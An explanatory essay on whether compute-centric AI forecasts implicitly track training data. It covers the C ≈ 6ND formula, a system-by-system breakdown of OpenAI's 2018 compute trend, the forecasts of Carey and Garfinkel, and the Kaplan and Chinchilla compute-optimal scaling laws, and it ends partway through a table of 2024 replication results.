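# Training compute as a stand-in for dataset size in AI forecasts

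## Training compute, model size and dataset size

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It has become a common measure of the scale of AI systems, and several influential forecasts of AI progress are based on it. Forecasters estimate how fast training compute is growing and how much a far more capable system would need, then predict when that amount will be reached. Models also need examples to learn from, but these forecasts mostly gave little attention to the number of examples. They may still have tracked the growth of data indirectly, if datasets grew along with compute. Whether that happened depends on how training compute relates to model size and dataset size.

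In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) name compute, data and algorithms as the three factors behind progress in machine learning. They study only compute, across 123 milestone systems, partly because it is the easiest of the three to quantify, and leave trends in dataset size to future work.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is in effect a very long formula containing adjustable numbers called parameters. N is the number of parameters. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI described in 2020, has about 175 billion. Training starts with more or less random values for the parameters and adjusts them until the formula gives useful answers.

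A language model reads text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text containing 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens.

Each step of training begins with a forward pass, in which the network takes in a batch of text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The loss, a single number, measures how far off the predictions were. For language models it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one in a thousand gives 6.9, so lower is better. The backward pass then works back through the network from the loss and computes, for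 every parameter, how much a small change in it would raise or lower the loss. Finally, the training program adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. GPT-3's batches held 3.2 million tokens, so its 300 billion training tokens correspond to more than 90,000 steps. An epoch is one full pass through a dataset, and training may run for less than one epoch or for many.

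The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or one multiplication. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures how many a chip performs each second. Some papers use the petaflop/s-day, which is the work a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does in a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

### Why training costs about six operations per parameter per token

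Almost all the arithmetic in a large language model is matrix multiplication. For each token, a layer of the network multiplies a list of numbers by a grid of n parameters. Each parameter multiplies one number from the list, and the layer adds the product to a running sum. That takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2n FLOP per token for the layer.

The backward pass has two jobs in the same layer. It must work out how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, because the layer before needs that result to carry the calculation further back, and it must work out how the loss depends on the layer's own parameters, because the update needs that. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, writes out the count for a single layer: each job is another matrix product of the same size and costs another 2n FLOP. Forward and backward together come to 6n per token.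 Summing over the layers and multiplying by D, the number of tokens the model processes, gives the formula on which most of the later argument turns:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

For GPT-3, that is 6 × (175 × 10⁹ parameters) × (300 × 10⁹ tokens), or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, from the same calculation with a more exact 174.6 billion parameters.

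The formula omits some operations that involve no parameters. In language models of this type, these are part of attention, the mechanism by which one token's calculation draws on other tokens. Kaplan and colleagues drop this term because it is small when the network is wide relative to the length of text it reads at once. With GPT-3's dimensions, the term is a little over 1% of the parameter term by their expression. The formula also omits the update at the end of each step, which is negligible because it happens once for a whole batch.

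Other departures are larger. Some training programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them, which requires a second forward pass. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts this pass, which raises the total from six operations per parameter per token to eight. Other networks need fewer operations because they use only some of their parameters on each token. T5, a Google language model with separate halves for reading and writing, puts each token through half its parameters, so Brown and colleagues count three operations per parameter per token for T5 and six for GPT-3. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which route each token to a few of many sub-networks, *Estimation*, part of the documentation for the research organisation Epoch AI's database of AI models, counts only the sub-networks in use. In all these cases,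 doubling the data still doubles the compute for a given design and model size.

A second way to estimate C uses hardware and training time instead of D. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes this method, which multiplies the training time by the number of chips, each chip's peak speed, and the fraction of that speed the run achieved. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, one of its Image GPT models, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. At 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s and an assumed 30% utilisation, that is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Researchers can therefore compile a long record of training compute without knowing how much data any of the models was trained on.

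### Compute alone does not fix the amount of data

N and D determine C, but the same C can come from a small model trained on a lot of data or a large model trained on little. The figures in Brown and colleagues and in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) include some striking pairs of such models. The last column is D divided by N.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens processed (D) | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter |
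|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 2,000 billion | 4.26 × 10²¹ | about 5,600 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.65 billion | 300 billion | 4.77 × 10²¹ | about 113 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.46 × 10²³ | about 1.2 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1,340 billion | 5.63 × 10²³ | about 19 |
| GPT-3 Small | 125 million | 300 billion | 2.25 × 10²⁰ | 2,400 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | about 1.7 |

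DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla used nearly the same amount of training compute, but Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and processed four times as many tokens. The two GPT-3 rows at the bottom are the smallest and largest of eight sizes that OpenAI trained, all on 300 billion tokens. Training compute rose about 1,400-fold from the smallest to the largest, so a reader who used compute as a stand-in for data would wrongly conclude that the amount of data had also risen.

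The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) favour training compute as a criterion partly because it combines parameters and training examples into one number, which allows a single threshold instead of two. But that number alone does not determine either quantity. At the guidelines' threshold of 10²³ FLOP, the formula allows a model with one billion parameters that has processed about 17 trillion tokens, or one with 100 billion parameters that has processed about 170 billion.

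### Examples processed and distinct data

D has so far meant the number of examples the model processes, counting repeats, but "dataset size" ordinarily means the number of different examples in the collection. Suppose one developer trains an image classifier by going through one million pictures ten times (ten epochs), and another trains an identical network by going through ten million pictures once. Both runs process ten million examples and use the same amount of compute, but the second developer had to find ten times as many pictures. In Epoch AI's general formula, the number of epochs and the number of examples appear only as a product, so the two runs cannot be told apart by their compute.

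*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) writes compute as C ≈ 6 × N × U × (1 + R), where U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of times training repeats them. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) also uses separate symbols for tokens processed and distinct tokens. Older papers were often less careful about this distinction, and the difference between the two numbers could be large. Kaplan and colleagues define D as the size of the dataset, but their standard run processed about 131 billion tokens (250,000 steps of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens each) from a training set of about 22 billion, which is roughly six epochs.

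The size of GPT-3's dataset depends on which tokens you count. OpenAI assembled about 499 billion tokens from five sources and trained the model on 300 billion. It sampled the sources unevenly: training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times and a collection of linked web pages 2.9 times, but only 44% of the filtered web crawl that made up most of the total. If no passage from the partly used sources came up twice, the epoch counts in Brown and colleagues imply that the model trained on about 238 billion distinct tokens. These three figures lie within about a factor of two of one another, which matters little in a forecast that spans many orders of magnitude. The gap matters more for an image network that runs through its dataset a hundred times, because it processes a hundred times as many examples as the dataset contains.

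Some systems generate their own training data. A program that learns a game by playing against itself can learn from every position it reaches, and a robot in a simulated room learns in much the same way. The amount of data then depends on how long the simulator runs. Such a system can process an enormous number of examples, most of them distinct, even though its developers have gathered no dataset in the usual sense. Compute is also less closely tied to the number of examples, because choosing moves takes extra forward passes with no backward pass, so the total can be well above 6ND.

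### What a compute-centric forecast is

A compute-centric forecast dates a future AI capability to the year when enough training compute will be available for it. Forecasters estimate how many FLOP it would take, with known methods, to train a model with that capability. They then project how much compute will be available each year, based on the price of computation and how much the richest developers will spend. Better algorithms lower the requirement over time, which makes the forecast date earlier.

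Suppose a capability needs 10³⁰ FLOP and the largest training run so far used 10²⁶, a gap of a factor of 10,000. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. At that pace, the gap would close in about six years, or a little over five if better algorithms also halve the requirement every two and a half years. The calculation doesn't include a number of tokens, although one may be implicit in the estimate of how much compute the capability needs.

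The best-known forecast of this type is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, which estimated the required compute by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. In its guide to the report, Epoch AI gives two reasons for the focus on compute. The first is that compute seemed the most likely bottleneck, since many successful algorithms had existed for decades before researchers could afford to run them at scale. The second, practical reason is that compute has a standard unit, unlike data. Pages of text, minutes of video and positions on a Go board are all data, but adding them up means little. This practical reason explains why a forecaster would leave out data, but it does not show that data kept pace with compute.

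### Three ways compute might stand in for data

The suggestion that compute-based forecasts tracked data all along can mean three different things, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

Training compute (C) depends on dataset size (D) because every example a model processes requires operations. But C is proportional to model size (N) multiplied by D, so growth in compute alone doesn't determine how much D grew. If compute rises 100-fold, N and D may each have grown tenfold, or one may have grown 100-fold while the other stayed the same. D here is the number of examples processed, including repeats, not the number of distinct examples.

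**The best use of C determines D.** Once a developer has set a compute budget C, choosing the model size N leaves C/6N tokens to train on. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) states the problem as finding the N that gives the lowest loss when D equals C/6N. A model that is too large trains on too little text, while one that is too small cannot make good use of all the text it gets. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the Chinchilla paper, found the best split by experiment for a wide range of budgets. Given such a scaling law, a forecast of compute implies a forecast of data, provided that developers know the law and want the lowest loss for their training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that some developers instead deliberately train a small model for longer than this optimum because it will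 be cheaper to run afterwards.

**Historically, datasets grew as C grew.** This is a claim about what developers did, and neither the formula nor the scaling laws can establish it. Datasets might have grown with compute even if nobody was optimising their size, because the internet was growing and text was cheap to collect. Dataset size might also have stayed the same while all the extra compute went to larger models, as it did across the eight sizes of GPT-3. Testing the claim requires N and D for each model over the years in which compute grew, including the years of the 2018 "AI and Compute" trend that first drew wide attention to that growth. If the claim is about datasets in the ordinary sense, testing it also requires the number of epochs.

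## How much data growth was inside the 2018 compute trend

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez reported that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold each year. OpenAI's original figure was 3.5 months, as AI Impacts noted in *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). Training compute rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017. A doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, would have given a sevenfold rise.

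Amodei and Hernandez named data as one of three drivers of progress, along with algorithms and compute, and counted both labelled collections and interactive environments as data. They tracked compute because it is "unusually quantifiable", whereas the other two are hard to track. They made no claim about how fast datasets were growing, so readers have to look for data growth in the individual systems behind the trend.

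"AI and Compute" attributes part of the growth to custom chips, but most of it to researchers finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Larger datasets are not part of its explanation. For 2016 and 2017, it lists huge batch sizes, architecture search and expert iteration as methods that let developers use far more chips. Developers can use any of these without collecting new examples. A larger batch takes more examples from the same dataset at each step. Architecture search trains thousands of networks on one dataset. Expert iteration, the approach behind AlphaGo Zero, has a program learn from games it plays itself.

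### How OpenAI estimated the compute

Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted operations directly:

compute = (multiply-adds per example) × 2 × 3 × (examples in the dataset) × (epochs)

The 2 × 3 is the same six as in C ≈ 6 × N × D, but here it multiplies the number of multiply-adds per example instead of the number of parameters. In a language model, each parameter takes part in about one multiply-add per token. The image networks of this period were convolutional, meaning they slide small grids of parameters across the whole picture and use each parameter many times. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) reports 144 million parameters for the 19-layer version of VGG, an Oxford image network. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports that the same network uses 19.6 billion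 multiply-adds per picture, which is about 136 for every parameter.

Where OpenAI lacked the detail to count operations, it estimated compute from chip time, usually assuming 33% utilisation for GPUs. For AlexNet it could use both methods, and the results were close, at 0.0054 petaflop/s-days from counting operations and 0.0058 from chip time. OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three.

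The graph has fifteen labelled systems, and OpenAI published worked calculations for eleven of them. Seven of these calculations count operations and include the amount of data. The other four use only chip time, so readers have to look up the training data in the original papers.

### A 20-fold rise on the same pictures

The table sets out six of the published calculations. A petaFLOP here is 10¹⁵ operations.

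| System | Dataset | Epochs | Multiply-adds per example | Compute (petaFLOP) | Relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 1.2 million images | 90 | 0.75 billion | 470 | 1 |
| VGG (2014) | 1.2 million images | 74 | 16 billion | 8,524 | 18 |
| ResNet (2015) | 1.2 million images | 128 | 11.4 billion | about 10,000 | 21 |
| Seq2Seq (2014) | 652 million words | 7.5 | 0.38 billion per word | 7,300 | 16 |
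| DeepSpeech2 (2015) | 12,000 hours of speech | 20 | 0.098 billion per fiftieth of a second | 26,000 | 55 |
| Neural architecture search (2016) | 50,000 images | 50 for each of 12,800 networks | 10 billion | 1.9 million | about 4,000 |

Between AlexNet and ResNet, training compute rose about 20-fold while the dataset stayed the same. Operations per image rose 15-fold and passes over the dataset rose 1.4-fold, which together account for the whole increase. VGG made fewer passes than AlexNet, so its operations per image grew slightly more than its total compute.

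The original papers support this, apart from some rounding. Kaiming He and colleagues trained on 1.28 million images, in batches of 256, for up to 600,000 steps. That is 154 million images processed, or 128 passes over 1.2 million images or 120 passes over 1.28 million. AlexNet processed about 108 million, so even counting repeats, the number of images processed grew only 1.4-fold.

At least five of the fifteen systems in the graph learned from essentially the same collection of labelled pictures, ImageNet. Besides the systems in these three rows, they include GoogLeNet, a leading entry in the 2014 ImageNet contest, and the network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), a close relative of AlexNet that trained for 70 epochs on a single GPU.

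Ten months before OpenAI's post, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* that GPUs and models had kept growing since 2012 while the largest dataset had not. They attributed this mainly to the lack of hand-checked image collections larger than ImageNet. A lab could buy more GPUs every year, but labelling images took human work that faster chips did not speed up.

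Neural architecture search is a more extreme case. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le used one network, the controller, to design others. Their program trained each proposed network, measured its accuracy on held-out images, and used that score to train the controller to propose better designs. After 12,800 networks, they took the best one. All of them trained on CIFAR-10, a set of images only 32 pixels square. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) lists 50,000 of these images as training data. Zoph and Le held back 5,000 of those to measure accuracy, so each network learned from 45,000.

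The search over 12,800 networks used about 4,000 times AlexNet's compute on a dataset 24 times smaller. By OpenAI's figures, training one of the networks took about 150 petaFLOP, a third of what AlexNet needed. OpenAI describes its measure as the compute used to train a single model, and it is debatable whether a search over thousands of models fits that description. "Amount of data" can mean the size of the dataset or the number of images processed, and the two differed greatly here. The search processed about 32 billion images across all the networks, some 300 times as many as AlexNet did, by using the same 50,000 pictures repeatedly.

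The two remaining rows use units that don't convert into images. Seq2Seq, a Google translation network, learned from 348 million words in one language and 304 million in another, and DeepSpeech2, a speech recogniser from Baidu, learned from recordings. Each used more compute than AlexNet, but there is no sensible answer to whether 12,000 hours of speech is more data than 1.2 million photographs. (The factors that OpenAI lists for Seq2Seq actually multiply to about 11,000 petaFLOP instead of 7,300, a discrepancy well inside the stated margin of error.)

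### Where the data did grow

Xception, an image network that François Chollet developed at Google, is one of the four systems whose compute OpenAI estimated from chip time alone. OpenAI based its figure of about 5 petaflop/s-days on 60 GPUs running for 30 days, without using the size of the dataset. *Xception* (Chollet, 2016) describes two sets of experiments, both on 60 GPUs. The ImageNet runs took about three days each, while the runs on JFT, an internal Google collection of more than 350 million images, took over a month each, so OpenAI's figure must refer to JFT.

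Xception was trained on about 290 times as many pictures as AlexNet and used about 950 times the compute. Chollet also trained the same design on the same number of chips with both ImageNet and JFT, which allows a cleaner comparison. JFT had nearly 300 times as many pictures, but training on it took only about ten times as long. He stopped the JFT runs well short of convergence, which he expected to take more than three months. If he used batches of 32, as Sun and colleagues did on a version of JFT, his 30 million steps covered the dataset fewer than three times. A developer with that many pictures can train with few passes over them, so a huge increase in distinct data may come with only a modest increase in compute.

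Google's translation system of 2016 also trained on far more data than its predecessors, but OpenAI had to guess how much compute it used. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that training on a public English–French benchmark of 36 million sentence pairs took six days on 96 GPUs, followed by three days of refinement by reinforcement learning. Google also trained models on its own translation corpora, which were two to three orders of magnitude larger for a given language pair, but the paper gives no training time for those models.

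OpenAI started from the nine days on the public benchmark, which come to about 2.4 petaflop/s-days. It then reasoned that the production model saw 100 to 1,000 times as much data, but went through it once instead of ten times, so that it processed 10 to 100 times as many examples. It took the geometric mean of 10 and 100, about 32, and multiplied. The result was 79 petaflop/s-days, about 15,000 times AlexNet's compute. (The estimate may be about 50% too high even on its own terms, since Google skipped the three-day refinement stage for the production models.)

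Compute and data rise together at this point on the graph only because OpenAI worked out the compute from the data, so it would be circular to use the translation system as evidence that one tracks the other. The system does show that data growth was large in a field where a company already had billions of examples. Translation, unlike image recognition, required no labeling because the existing human translations served as labels.

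### AlphaGo Zero made its own data

AlphaGo Zero, the system at the top of the 300,000-fold range, generated all its training data by playing Go against itself. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) puts its training at 4.9 million games and 1,860 petaflop/s-days, about 340,000 times the compute of AlexNet.

How much data that represents depends on what counts as an example. The 4.9 million games were about four times as many as AlexNet's images, but the program learns from positions, and each game contains many. By the figures Carey quotes, the human games DeepMind used for the original AlphaGo contained 29.4 million positions in 160,000 games, or about 184 per game. At that rate, 4.9 million games contain about 900 million positions, 750 times AlexNet's image count, though many are near-duplicates because consecutive positions differ by one move. If data instead means the interactive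 environment, as in OpenAI's definition, then the data was the rules of Go and didn't grow at all.

AlphaGo Zero produced its training games by playing against itself, so its data grew automatically with compute. A forecaster can't use that growth to estimate how fast people can collect examples of things a computer can't simulate.

The number of examples a system processes is, on its own, a poor guide to its training compute. DQN, an earlier system on the same graph, was a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games. It made five million updates with 32 examples each, for a total of 160 million examples. That is more than AlexNet processed, but DQN used about a two-hundredth of the compute because its network was tiny.

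Without AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and OpenAI's Dota bot, which all learned by self-play, the rise in training compute since AlexNet is about 15,000-fold and ends with the translation system. If the translation system is also left out, because its compute figure is inferred, the rise is about 4,000-fold and ends with the architecture search, which used fewer pictures than AlexNet.

### The trend against a square-root yardstick

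One possible rule for how data grew with compute is the 2022 Chinchilla result that the best number of training tokens for a language model grows roughly as the square root of compute. Under this rule, a 300,000-fold rise in compute would go with about a 550-fold rise in data, from AlexNet's 1.2 million images to about 660 million.

Applying this rule to systems from before 2018 is anachronistic because no one had it then. It also describes language models, not image classifiers or Go programs. It therefore can't show whether these developers used too little or too much data, but it does give a definite number to compare with what happened.

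| Comparison | Growth in compute | Growth in data under the square-root rule | Actual growth in distinct examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet | 21-fold | 4.6-fold | none |
| AlexNet to neural architecture search | 4,000-fold | 63-fold | 24-fold decrease |
| AlexNet to Xception on JFT | 950-fold | 31-fold | 290-fold |
| Seq2Seq to Google's translation system | about 900-fold | 30-fold | very roughly 300- to 3,000-fold |
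| AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero | 340,000-fold | about 580-fold | 4-fold in games, 750-fold in positions |

The translation row is the least reliable. It is based on the assumptions that a sentence has about 25 words, which converts Seq2Seq's 304 million words in one language into 12 million sentence pairs, and that Google's production corpus is 100 to 1,000 times the size of the benchmark's 36 million pairs. Its compute figure is also circular, as described above.

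Even so, the errors are large and go both ways. Applied to the compute figures alone, the rule overestimates the data by a factor of nearly 5 for ResNet and about 1,500 for the architecture search, and underestimates it by a factor of about 9 for Xception. It comes close only for AlphaGo Zero counted in positions, which looks like a coincidence because the rule is off by a factor of about 140 when the same run is counted in games. A different exponent wouldn't help much, because no fixed power of compute gives zero growth for one image recogniser and 290-fold growth for another.

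Data growth is hard to read from the trend partly because of how OpenAI chose the systems. It wanted well-known results, from any field, that used a lot of compute for their time. The graph therefore includes systems trained on photographs, sentences and Go games, and much of the change along the trend line is a change of task. Compute can be compared across tasks because a FLOP is the same everywhere, but photographs, sentences and Go positions are different units of data. There is therefore no single figure for how much data grew from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Data growth can be measured within one field, but it varied with how hard the examples were to get.

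### How Carey and Garfinkel read the trend

The first forecasts based on OpenAI's figures focused mostly on cost and comparisons with the human brain. Two of the forecasters wrote guest posts for AI Impacts, a project that studies when advanced AI might arrive.

In a July 2018 essay, Ryan Carey first estimated how long the trend could last. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. Compute was rising tenfold a year while its price fell tenfold only every four to twelve years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that pace, the cost would reach $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in five or six. Much cheaper specialised chips might add three or four years. He concluded that the trend could continue for at most 3.5 to 10 more years.

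Carey then asked which milestones the trend would pass along the way. One is the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. Based on the median of the available estimates, this is about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would reach within 3.5 years. He assumes an AI that learns as efficiently as a person from "similar data", and then counts only the operations.

A second milestone takes the number of training examples into account. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, which is nearly 300 years of play at an hour a game. Carey's milestone was the compute needed to run a simulated brain for that long. This is about sixteen times the eighteen-year figure, and the trend would take fourteen more months to reach it. He added that general intelligence ought to take more examples than Go, though prior knowledge might reduce the number, as it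 had for the original AlphaGo, which used about a tenth as many games.

Carey did discuss data, as something that makes a system more expensive to train. A slower learner needs more examples and therefore more compute, which pushes the date later. He didn't ask whether the examples would exist, which is easy to answer for Go but much harder for whatever a general intelligence would learn from. His cost limits would be the same whether or not the examples existed.

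In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a post revised in February 2019, Ben Garfinkel draws a gloomier conclusion from the same figures. He argues that people who learn that compute has grown faster than they thought should lower their estimate of how much progress each unit of compute produces, because the progress they had seen took more compute than they had realised. Growth that fast would also run into limits sooner, so if compute was a main driver of progress, progress should slow before long. He points out that observers of other fields routinely interpret fast-rising inputs this way. Drug companies, for instance, worry that their spending keeps climbing while the rate of new drugs does not.

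Garfinkel allows for a more optimistic reading, but only if someone can show how much compute matches the human brain, that this much will be available before growth stops, and that having it would be nearly enough to train very capable systems quickly. A shortage of training data would be an obvious objection to the last step, but he doesn't mention it, and when he writes about "data" he means OpenAI's compute figures.

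Data also matters to his main argument, because measuring the return on compute requires knowing what else changed. From AlexNet to ResNet the training images stayed the same, so any improvement came from extra compute and better designs. Where the dataset grew as well, some of the improvement came from the data. Sun and colleagues trained one 101-layer network on ImageNet alone and pretrained another of the same design on 300 million JFT images before training it on ImageNet. Pretraining raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.5% to 79.2%, but it also took two months on 50 GPUs, so the gain didn't come from the data alone.

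## Why the best use of a compute budget fixes both parameters and tokens

The systems behind the 2018 trend followed no common rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data. Language model researchers later found one by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitting a formula to their losses. For any compute budget, the formula gives the best number of parameters and the best number of tokens.

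### The loss law

The usual formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the final loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, and the other five symbols are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated them from DeepMind's runs as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

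E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because text is partly unpredictable. A loss of 1.82 means the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 16%. E depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens.

A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size. With α at 0.3478, doubling the parameters cuts this term by 21%. B/D^β is the extra loss from training the model with a finite number of updates on a finite sample of text. Doubling the tokens cuts this term by 22%.

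More of one input can't fully make up for a shortage of the other. With these constants, a model with one billion parameters would never get below a loss of about 2.17, however much text it was trained on. A model trained on 20 billion tokens would have about the same limit, however large it was.

### Minimising the loss for a fixed budget

A fixed budget leaves D = C/(6N) tokens for a model of size N, and substituting this into the loss law gives

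L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

Now the loss depends on N alone. A larger model reduces the second term but increases the third. The loss is lowest where these two effects cancel, which is where the derivative with respect to N is zero. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, work through this calculation. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by N gives

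α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At this point, a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much from its size as it would lose from having fewer tokens. Replacing D with C/(6N) again and solving for N gives the best model size, and dividing C/6 by that gives the best number of tokens:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

G is a constant equal to (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The two exponents add up to one because N × D has to equal C/6. The exponent for N has β in its numerator, even though β describes the data, because the data term shrinks quickly as tokens are added when β is large. A developer then needs fewer extra tokens and can spend more of a growing budget on parameters.

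If α and β are equal, the best N and D both grow as compute to the power of one half, so the number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the exponents are 0.513 for parameters and 0.487 for tokens, so the best number of tokens per parameter falls by only about 6% for each tenfold increase in compute.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) goes further and takes both α and β to be exactly one third. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is then (B/A)³ for any compute budget. Its predictions agreed well with DeepMind's runs and with Farseer, a separate collection of runs.

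### The rule of 20 tokens per parameter

Hoffmann and colleagues list the best number of training tokens for models from 400 million to 10 trillion parameters. The ratio of tokens to parameters stays between 20 and about 22, which is where the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the rule as a calibration based on real training runs, because the fitted constants don't yield it cleanly.

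The rule turns a compute budget into a model size and a token count. If D = 20N, then C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N is the square root of C/120.

For 10²⁴ FLOP, that gives about 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens. For 10²⁶ FLOP, it gives about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. A 100-fold increase in compute therefore raises parameters and tokens tenfold each.

### The 2020 result: mostly larger models

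Kaplan and colleagues had asked the same question two years earlier and reached a very different answer. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the best model size grew as C^0.73, which meant that the number of training tokens should grow as C^0.27. Their result implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model about five times as large on only about twice as many tokens.

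They also found that nearly all the extra tokens should go into larger batches, since the best batch size grew as C^0.24 and the number of training steps only as C^0.03. Their explanation was that larger models need fewer examples to reach a given loss, so the best plan was to train a very large model and stop long before its loss levelled off.

The same paper contains another rule about data that is easy to confuse with this one. It estimates how much data a model needs to avoid overfitting, which is when a model learns the peculiarities of its training text and does worse on new text. Under that rule, a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data. The rule applies to training on a fixed collection of text until the loss stops improving, which, according to the paper, is usually not the most efficient use of compute. Under the paper's compute-efficient rule, a model eight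 times as large is trained on only about twice as many tokens.

Developers' choices were at least consistent with this advice. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, most of the largest language models by early 2022 had trained on about 300 billion tokens each, although the biggest was three times the size of GPT-3.

### The 2022 result: equal growth

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best way to split a compute budget between parameters and tokens.

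- **Training curves.** They trained each model size for four different lengths, spanning a factor of 16. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they recorded which run had the lowest loss. The best model size and the best number of tokens both grew as C^0.50.
- **Fixed budgets.** They chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes on each. Plotted against model size, the losses for each budget form a valley, and the bottom of the valley is the best size. This gave exponents of 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens.
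- **The loss law.** They fitted the formula above to the final losses of all the runs and minimised it. This gave 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens.

All three results were far from 0.73 and 0.27, and they implied that existing models were much too large for the compute spent on them. By the training-curve estimates, a model the size of GPT-3 should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as GPT-3 was.

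DeepMind then tested the prediction at full scale. The three methods gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget. DeepMind used that budget to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on over four times as many tokens as Gopher. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every section of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. It did worse than Gopher on only four of 62 tasks in BIG-bench, another collection of tests.

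This is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget, but it is a single comparison. The two models also differed in their optimiser (the rule for updating parameters), their mix of sources and, slightly, their tokeniser. The paper notes that test passages were more likely to have appeared in Chinchilla's training data, so it gives less weight to the text-prediction results. A test at one budget also can't establish the exponents, which depend on the hundreds of smaller runs. In those runs, the best model size grew a little more slowly at the highest budgets than a power law predicts, so the paper may still have overestimated how large the biggest models should be.

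### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. Training programs usually lower it gradually to a minimum at the end of the run. Kaplan's team used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model. When they measured a model's loss after far fewer tokens, the learning rate had barely begun to fall. The loss was therefore higher than a short run with a schedule matched to its length would have achieved, which may have made short runs look worse than they were.

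Two teams tested this in 2024 and found that it explained little of the gap. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Tomer Porian and colleagues first reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected its method one step at a time, over more than 900 training runs. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a web-text dataset. Each row includes the corrections from the rows above, except that the last row goes back to a constant learning rate. The last column is calculated from the exponents.

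| Method | Exponent for parameters | Best tokens per parameter across the budgets tested | Implied growth in tokens for 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 | 5-fold |
| Counting the last layer | 0.706 | 9 to 232 | 15-fold |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.602 | 7 to 50 | 39-fold |
| Learning-rate schedule matched to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 | 52-fold |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each model size | 0.497 | 14 to 16 | 103-fold |

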